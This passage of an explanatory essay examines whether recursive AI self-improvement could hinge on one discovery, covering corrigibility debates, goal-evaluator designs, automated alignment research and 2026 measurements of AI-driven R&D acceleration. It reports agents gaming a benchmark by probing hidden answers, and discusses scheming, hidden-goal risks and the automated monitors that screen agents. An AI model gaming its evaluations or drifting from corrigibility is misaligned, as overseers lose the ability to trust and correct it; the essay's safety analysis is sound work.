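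| Breakthroughs left | Share of the gap closed by the last | Size of that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 years |
| 2 | 50% | 10 years |
| 4 | 25% | 5 years |
| 10 | 10% | 2 years |
| 100 | 1% | about 10 weeks |

The calculation changes if the parts work only together. If four parts provide no benefit until all are present, adding the fourth closes the whole gap. In an intermediate case, each missing part might halve a system's performance. A system missing four parts would then work at a sixteenth of its full ability, and adding the last part would double its performance, however many were missing at first.

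The project hasn't settled how many breakthroughs remain. It suggests that AI has had three major paradigms so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It would count up to two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs as "few", which includes the possibility that today's methods are enough. "Intermediate" means three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed four things that were still missing: understanding language and common sense, building knowledge cumulatively, discovering hierarchies, and managing one's own thinking. Each might take several breakthroughs, though language models have since made obvious progress on the first.

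The project also compares some well-known positions. Its "jump" is one that happens around human level without any help from self-improvement.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump around human level | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with some doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
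| Many comparably powerful AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes is close to Yudkowsky on the jump, though he doesn't think self-improvement is needed for it.

### A decade of language models

Language models haven't developed through breakthroughs of equal size, though assuming so makes the arithmetic easier. Ho and colleagues' estimate of an eight-month halving time (90% interval: 2 to 22 months) implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

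They began by removing inventions from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most inventions had given less than a twofold gain. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models, introduced in 2017), together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Both figures account for only a tiny part of the 22,000.

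Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain depended on scale. They trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the level of performance they required. They estimated it at about 77 times with the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 times with those of 2023. Another gain of 3.7 times came from a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. With the other improvements they counted, the total gain was 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer contributed 72% of the total.

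These are long extrapolations, since the largest model the researchers trained had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Few people have studied how to get the best out of LSTMs at scale, so LSTMs may be better than these results suggest. The researchers also didn't test the choice of training data, which might explain some of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000. But when they varied the key estimate by 25% in either direction, the two largest advances still made up most of the explained gain. Ten equally important inventions would each have supplied a tenth of it, and a model of progress that assumes equal steps will understate the chance that one of the remaining steps is very large.

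### Was the transformer a discontinuity?

On the headline trend, in which the computing power needed halves every eight months, the transformer was a jump of about four years, which isn't large. Ho and colleagues had put its gain at about 60-fold, close to Gundlach's 77-fold, and either figure is about six halvings. AI Impacts counts only jumps of ten years or more. At the eight-month rate, a ten-year jump would need a gain of about 33,000-fold, more than the whole improvement from 2012 to 2023.

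But that trend includes the transformer's own contribution. If the transformer accounted for a factor of 352 in the 22,000-fold gain, everything else combined gave only about 63 times (22,000/352) in roughly a decade. At that rate, a gain of 352 times equals about 14 years of all other progress, which is above AI Impacts' ten-year line. The gain of 77 times at 2017 budgets equals about ten and a half years, just over that line.

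The baseline has probably changed since then. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the computing power needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting improvements made after a model's initial training. At that pace, another 77-fold gain would equal between one year and 19 months of ordinary progress. When ordinary progress is this fast, a discovery has to be far larger to count as a discontinuity.

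AI Impacts examined two AI trends, and neither had a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess programs. The other was the error rate in an image-labeling competition. AlexNet made a famous advance in that competition in 2012, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

The transformer was a single invention, but much of its benefit arrived gradually, as developers spent more on computing power. An equally important invention today could have its full effect much sooner, because the computers already exist. But it might be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms could do worse than existing ones in small tests and better at large scale. A self-improving system that tested its ideas on small models would discard such an algorithm. Epoch AI likewise found that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained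 with relatively little computing power, work best in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that this pattern could support an argument for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

All this history is about one family of systems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that to the extent that the steady gains in efficiency came from a long series of small improvements, this was because language models depend so heavily on data and computing power. A brain-like algorithm might develop differently. That is a fair objection to using the transformer as a forecast, but it leaves his own figure of 0 to 30 person-years without any precedent in machine learning.

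The years after 2017 also show why one great discovery might not be enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that the later transformer changes they tested gave only small gains, which didn't grow with scale. The same could happen with a self-improving system. If a discovery raised k to 1.2, but improvements then became harder to find and k fell by 0.1 each round, the gains would grow for two rounds, level off and then shrink. Together they would add up to about eight times the first gain. To keep improving for longer, the system would have to make the next discovery of that size itself.

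## Could one discovery make it safe?

A discovery that makes self-improvement work would not necessarily make it safe. Suppose the one missing part is a method that reliably picks changes that will raise a system's ability, and someone finds it. The system can then keep improving itself. But the method measures only ability, so it will accept a change that raises ability even if that change also makes the system less likely to comply when told to shut down.

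The discovery could make the system less safe. If it let the system revise itself a hundred times as often, developers would have to cut the failure rate per revision a hundredfold just to keep the overall risk the same.

Self-improvement could sustain itself without being safe. A single advance might achieve both, for example if a new learning method worked only as long as the system kept accepting correction. Or an advance might supply the last missing part, if developers already had a self-sustaining loop, tests that stayed valid and a way to undo bad changes, and lacked only a reliable way to make successors accept correction too. People would probably remember that last step as the discovery that made self-improvement safe, although it would have achieved little without the others.

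### Does corrigibility repair itself?

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that an AI system may only need to be roughly corrigible at the start, because such a system will tend to become more corrigible over time. He uses the word broadly, to describe a system that helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control of their resources.

Christiano argues that an agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in its version of what its overseers want carries over and may get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it has those slightly wrong, it can tell that the overseers would like the error fixed. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He calls the range of designs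 that correct themselves in this way a broad "basin of attraction".

Suppose each new version adds one unit of error to the system's idea of what its overseers want. If every version also inherits all the earlier errors, the total reaches 100 units after 100 versions. If every version instead removes a fifth of the error it inherits, the total levels off at five units. But this holds only while the system remains corrigible, so each change must be small enough to keep it in the basin.

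Christiano would get such a system by building an agent that acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, including their preference that it stay correctable. It might choose actions by predicting how happy the overseers would be with each one. When they press the off button, it turns off because they prefer that, so it doesn't need the finely balanced rewards that caused trouble in the shutdown-button designs. It also doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people object to lies.

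If this works, it makes the system corrigible and repairs its goals as well as preserving them, but it doesn't provide a sound test of ability. It also requires the agent's predictions about its overseers to stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, where Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on corrigibility that a system had learned from examples unless people could state the principle simply enough to check it themselves. A system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasoned, so it wouldn't be a principle for the system to reconsider. His reply depends on how future systems work internally, which neither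 of them could test in 2017.

*The limits of corrigibility* argues instead that, beyond a few simple cases such as an off button, strong corrigibility requires the system to work out what people value. Suppose an AI system has two designs for its successor and knows that its overseers will approve whichever one it describes first, even if it describes both accurately. To avoid manipulating them, it has to know which design they would choose after careful thought, and that depends on their values. A mistake here matters more when the successor is more powerful.

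Jeremy Gillen's objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) applies most directly to repeated self-improvement. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They soon fix the leaks, but more tests on the lake won't reveal flaws that appear only in a storm, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

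The real test of an AI system's safety might come after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned itself along the way and thought hard about its own aims. Developers can train away any fault they see, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the system to pass their tests. The system can't help them much either, because it can't reliably predict what it will pursue after changes it hasn't undergone.

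In the arithmetic above, suppose that a tenth of each new unit of error stays invisible until conditions change. After 100 versions, the visible error has levelled off at 4.5 units, so the system would appear stable in tests, but the hidden error has reached 10 units and is still growing.

Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. That evidence consists largely of hidden flaws he can imagine in systems nobody has built, and he acknowledges that estimating the risk this way could exaggerate it. But he identifies a gap in Christiano's argument, because a system's willingness to accept correction does not help with errors that neither it nor its overseers can detect.

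### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer, suggested a way to avoid having an agent whose goals must survive each revision. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he described AI systems as service providers that each perform certain tasks. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said AI research itself consists of relatively narrow technical tasks that developers could automate on the way to advanced AI.

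For example, one service might propose network designs, another might select training data, and a third might test the results. A better testing service helps developers choose better designs, which then produce better models to do the testing. This recursive improvement happens across the whole collection of services, so no single service has to aim at becoming more capable. Drexler's report gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and still be safe.

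This arrangement would meet some of the requirements for a safe design. People could inspect or replace one service without rebuilding the rest, and could keep the service that tests changes separate from the ones that propose them. No service would have to certify its own successor, which would avoid the problem of an agent trusting its own proofs.

The collection of services as a whole could still drift from its intended purpose. If the design service produces designs that score well, and the data service selects data that raises the scores, the collection will become very good at passing its tests even if no service has that goal. Services built on the same underlying model might also share the same blind spots. Someone would still have to monitor the whole system, and at high speed that could be as hard as monitoring a single agent.

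Developers could adopt the services model without any discovery, but they could also abandon it if a single agent did the work better. Some early evidence suggests that one would. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of research steps than when they organised their own work. Agents with no set workflow ran small experiments first and committed to full training only if an idea held up. These were informal findings from development runs, and a fixed workflow isn't the same as a set of separate services, but the results suggest that dividing research into prescribed tasks makes agents less effective.

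### A goal evaluator that never changes

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed keeping a single self-improving system but leaving unchanged the part that judges whether it is achieving its goal. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) argued informally that such a system could preserve its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. The name stands for "goal-oriented learning meta-architecture", where a meta-architecture is a framework that developers can put around many different AI systems.

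He had sketched a very similar framework four years earlier. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, took the title from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps reminding it of its original goals. The sketch has seven parts:

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal | No, it sits outside the system |
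| Historical repository | Records past actions, internal states and surroundings | No, it only accumulates records |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates which futures a given program would lead to | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Tester | Checks predictors against the historical record | No |
| Metaprogram | Chooses the operating program, predictor and searcher | No |

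The searcher first suggests a new operating program, P. The predictor estimates the probability that P will lead to each possible future, W, and the goal evaluator gives each future a score, G(W). The metaprogram then picks the program with the highest expected score:

*expected score of P = sum over all W of (probability that P leads to W) × G(W)*

The same process can replace the predictor with one that would have done better on past data, or the searcher with one that finds better programs. The goal includes keeping the framework intact, and Goertzel conjectured that the system would do so as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but didn't finish it.

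GOLEM's main advantage is stability with less rigidity than a Gödel machine. Its searcher can use ordinary trial and error, and most of its working parts can improve without limit. Like the statistical mechanism of Wu, Yin and colleagues, it puts the evaluator out of the system's reach.

But GOLEM leaves out corrigibility. If the goal evaluator for the chemical plants ignores the river, every later version will ignore it too. A system whose goals include preserving its framework may also have a reason to stop people from changing the evaluator. Goertzel recognised that the hardest problem was designing an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed and still keep to its spirit. He suggested basing it on a computer-generated aggregate of what people want, but living with a superhuman AI would change what people want. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but the last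 evaluator in any such chain would have no supervisor.

The evaluator also has to remain reliable under extensive search. Suppose it wrongly gives the highest score to one future in a million. A searcher that examines a billion futures will find about a thousand of these mistakes, and the metaprogram will favour any program that leads to one. A better searcher will find more of them. The tester has a similar weakness, since two predictors can match the historical record equally well but make completely different predictions about plans unlike anything in it.

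In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel no longer treats a fixed goal as the only aim. He looks for systems that either keep their goals or change them in a controlled way, while preserving certain critical features. That would allow people to correct a system's goals, but someone must still decide which features are critical.

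### Can AI do the alignment research?

If people can't find a safe design themselves, they might build an AI system that can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. One generation of AI agents, together with human researchers, studies how to align the next. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. People hand over more of the work each time.

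Agents that can do the research themselves could supply any of the missing properties, since they would work on whatever was missing. This would count as a single discovery only in an unusual sense, because the decisive step would be building the agents that make the discoveries.

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of the idea on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered". For example, the weak teacher might get 60% of answers right, while the strong model would get 80% after training on the correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after training on the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

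Nine agents worked on the problem, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, with a weak teacher of about half a billion parameters and a strong model of about four billion.

Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even without separate starting directions, the agents scored almost three times as high as the people, though they quickly settled on similar ideas.

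The comparison favours the agents. They worked far more hours, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them partly fit their methods to the test. Performance on other tasks is a fairer measure. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still double the human result. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

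Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show how the one that scored 0.97 would have done. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the model's judgements was too simple.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new tricks.

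### From small models to a successor

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tried something closer to recursive self-improvement. Agents devised training methods for small open models to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For every fault, the best method produced a model that outscored the untrained one on a test the agents had never seen. The agents needed several different tests to work with, because methods they developed against a single test didn't generalise.

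Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead may be luck.

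In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

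So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which any long chain of successors would involve. They also didn't test whether the newly aligned model could align another.

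They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than ability. Each of their experiments took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Some dangerous faults may appear only after a system has worked by itself for days, so each experiment testing for those faults would take far longer.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming. The agents might produce a convincing but false safety assessment, leading developers to deploy a dangerous system.

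The difficulty lies in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. A safety assessment depends on many judgements such as whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a superhuman one, which is much harder to check than whether a piece of code runs. Both of Anthropic's experiments deliberately used problems with clear scores, so they provide little evidence about such tasks.

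Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, because training removes the ones they catch. Some of the remaining mistakes may also be unlike those people make, so reviewers might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for.

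An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose developers initially think a system is as likely to be scheming as not. They run ten studies, each of which would always clear a harmless system and would clear a scheming one half the time. All ten clear it. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any system, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and people may not be able to find them among thousands of papers.

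Human researchers make mistakes too. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because deploying a dangerous system could be what exposes their error. This is less of a worry for early systems, which are too weak to do much damage and whose failures developers can learn from. It becomes serious when systems are capable enough that one failure would be irreversible.

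A good general method for weak-to-strong supervision would perhaps be the nearest thing here to a decisive discovery, and Anthropic suggests using one to train agents for fuzzier research. But in the experiments, the researchers calculated the scores using correct answers that they kept from the agents, and nobody has such answers for a successor's hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would need to predict how the training carried over to tasks they couldn't grade, or find a better way to grade them. One possibility is to have two AI systems debate a question, so that people only need to judge the point that decides it, but existing versions don't deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

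### The automated researcher has to be aligned first

Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research comes close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI system to do all future alignment research and then step back, building it is the last alignment work they do. If that system isn't aligned with people, they have no later chance to correct it. He allows one exception, a system that faithfully simulates human beings and consults them, which isn't possible today.

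This is a strong objection to handing over everything at once, but a weaker one to a gradual handover, in which people check the work of early agents that are less capable and easier to understand. Bowkis and colleagues' version also requires the first agents to be free of scheming, but that is easier to establish for them than for a superintelligence. But people would have to keep making meaningful checks as the agents improved, and Conitzer doubts that humans could follow a fast process or judge its more complex decisions. If self-improvement goes ahead, he would still rather have automated alignment research than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

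### Is there one insight to find?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that anyone, human or AI, will find a single idea that makes AI safe. He expects safety to resemble computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of protection. If three layers fail independently and each misses a tenth of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three.

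Even a good idea would need people to put it into practice. Finding a flaw in a program helps little if its makers have no secure way to send out a fix. In 1996, researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. A self-improving AI might go through many generations in far less time.

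Barak also rejects the plan of building an AI scientist, having it solve alignment, and only then deploying powerful AI. He expects abilities to improve gradually and unevenly, so companies will already be using AI widely for high-stakes work by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He would reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety throughout.

His argument assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of present ones. If Byrnes is right about a missing brain-like algorithm, a new kind of system could arrive with little warning, and some of today's layers of protection might not apply to it. The comparison with computer security also leaves room for decisive ideas. Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, let strangers exchange secrets over an open line, which had seemed impossible. But it solved one well-defined problem, and engineers have spent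 the decades since fixing the systems around it.

Jeff Clune is more hopeful that self-improvement can contribute to its own safety. He co-founded Recursive, the company Socher runs, so he has a stake in the answer. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that people will build self-improving AI anyway and that those who care about safety should be among them. He also points to methods that he and others now at Recursive developed to search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates a wide variety of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Developers can use the failures to repair the model, and a more capable search system should find more of them.

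The results from Chen and colleagues support Clune's case, but only for faults that researchers already know how to measure. If a fault is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a test, the agents have no way to measure their progress on it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the faults of past generations to predict those of the next, which would help to the extent that the new faults resemble the old ones.

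## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If self-improvement is gradual, AI companies should already be getting faster as AI does more of the work, whereas if it depends on one discovery, AI research should continue at about its usual pace until someone makes it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all released figures in the second half of 2026 that help show which is happening.

### Two years of progress in one

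The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November.

Anthropic let METR see scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, counts of the code its teams produced, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR says Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of this access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

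METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

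With only a few models to plot, a one-off leap is hard to tell from a lasting speed-up. thezvi points out that, from released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes new models like these.

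Making two years of progress in one year also puts Anthropic only about a year ahead of its old trend. Even if a single advance had caused that whole gain, the jump would be small compared with the ten-year jumps AI Impacts looked for.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and all other causes together to about 1.2 times.

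Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. But the two sets of figures needn't conflict. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, perhaps because people are waiting for experiments to finish, the total speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85 times.

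The 1.9-fold figure could still be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* METR's concern that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or language model can grade, not to "messy" ones. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, or the index may have understated it. If the old rate was 25% higher than it appeared, the speed-up would be about 1.5-fold. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

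People can also speed up AI progress without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over the same few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and gave models more computing power to answer each question. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers hadn't been training models for those conditions.

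METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a serious one. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding is still notable, because METR would have expected ideas to get harder to find and progress to depend heavily on computing power. If so, a marked acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input, and AI labour is an obvious candidate.

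### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, and several of the conclusions did. Readers can follow the argument from the capability index fairly well, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

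Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the details means that only a company and one small nonprofit have the best evidence on a question of great public importance. Even that evidence might not settle the question, because METR found several plausible readings of much of it and its own staff disagreed.

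Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast. But METR separately reviewed the company's August risk report and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person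 supervises.

More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development had reached AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5. An AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution itself.

Anthropic made the estimate from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to rate the work. The estimate therefore depends on what staff wrote down and on how accurately Claude rates its own contribution.

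AI's ability may have improved steadily even though the share of tasks it leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, because a task counts only once AI passes a threshold. Suppose AI does between 60% and 80% of each task, with tasks spread evenly over that range, and "leads" means doing at least 80%. If AI then did ten percentage points more of every task, it would lead half of them.

The tasks that Claude led, about a quarter of the work, can't explain most of the acceleration. If those tasks took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rest of the speed-up would have to come from tasks where people and AI work together. This fits what Anthropic told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly through assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon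 matter more.

Human supervision is also limited. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People can still stop this loop, but they rely on other AI systems to detect when they should.

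### Google DeepMind's smaller change

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in its October safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. It found no significant overall speed-up in AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) sets out the evidence, which includes a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI had written more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes without human work in September, up from 7.5% in April. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

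DeepMind's own index of progress, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The new rate is about 1.3 times the old one, which is the low end of what METR thought plausible for Anthropic. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about half a year of data, a real speed-up of this size could easily go undetected. Although the two indexes aren't directly comparable, the companies' results conflict less than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest.

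Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. But at a round-table discussion about Argon, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini and that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November, The News International reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

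Both men may be using the term in its loosest sense, to mean AI that helps human researchers. AI may also have started contributing more after September. But Kavukcuoglu's remark fits poorly with the explanation his lab gave a few weeks earlier for Argon's score, and the report has the advantage of including measurements.

### Research without a clear next step

Agents do worse when they have to find improvements on their own to a problem that people have already worked hard on. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, with 82 improvements averaging a little over 4% each.

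METR gave six AI models the code from the 78th record and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. The models were better value than people only on small budgets, of $3,300 at most. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

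Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. But the writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks still make AI look more capable than it is. Data from inside OpenAI and Google indicate that the tasks AI can reliably complete in everyday work are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

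AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Such judgement was a candidate for the missing part that might suddenly make self-improvement work, but here it is improving while people still supply much of it.

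### A steep fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, covers models since GPT-3.5. It concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of data. The measure is called loss:

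*loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

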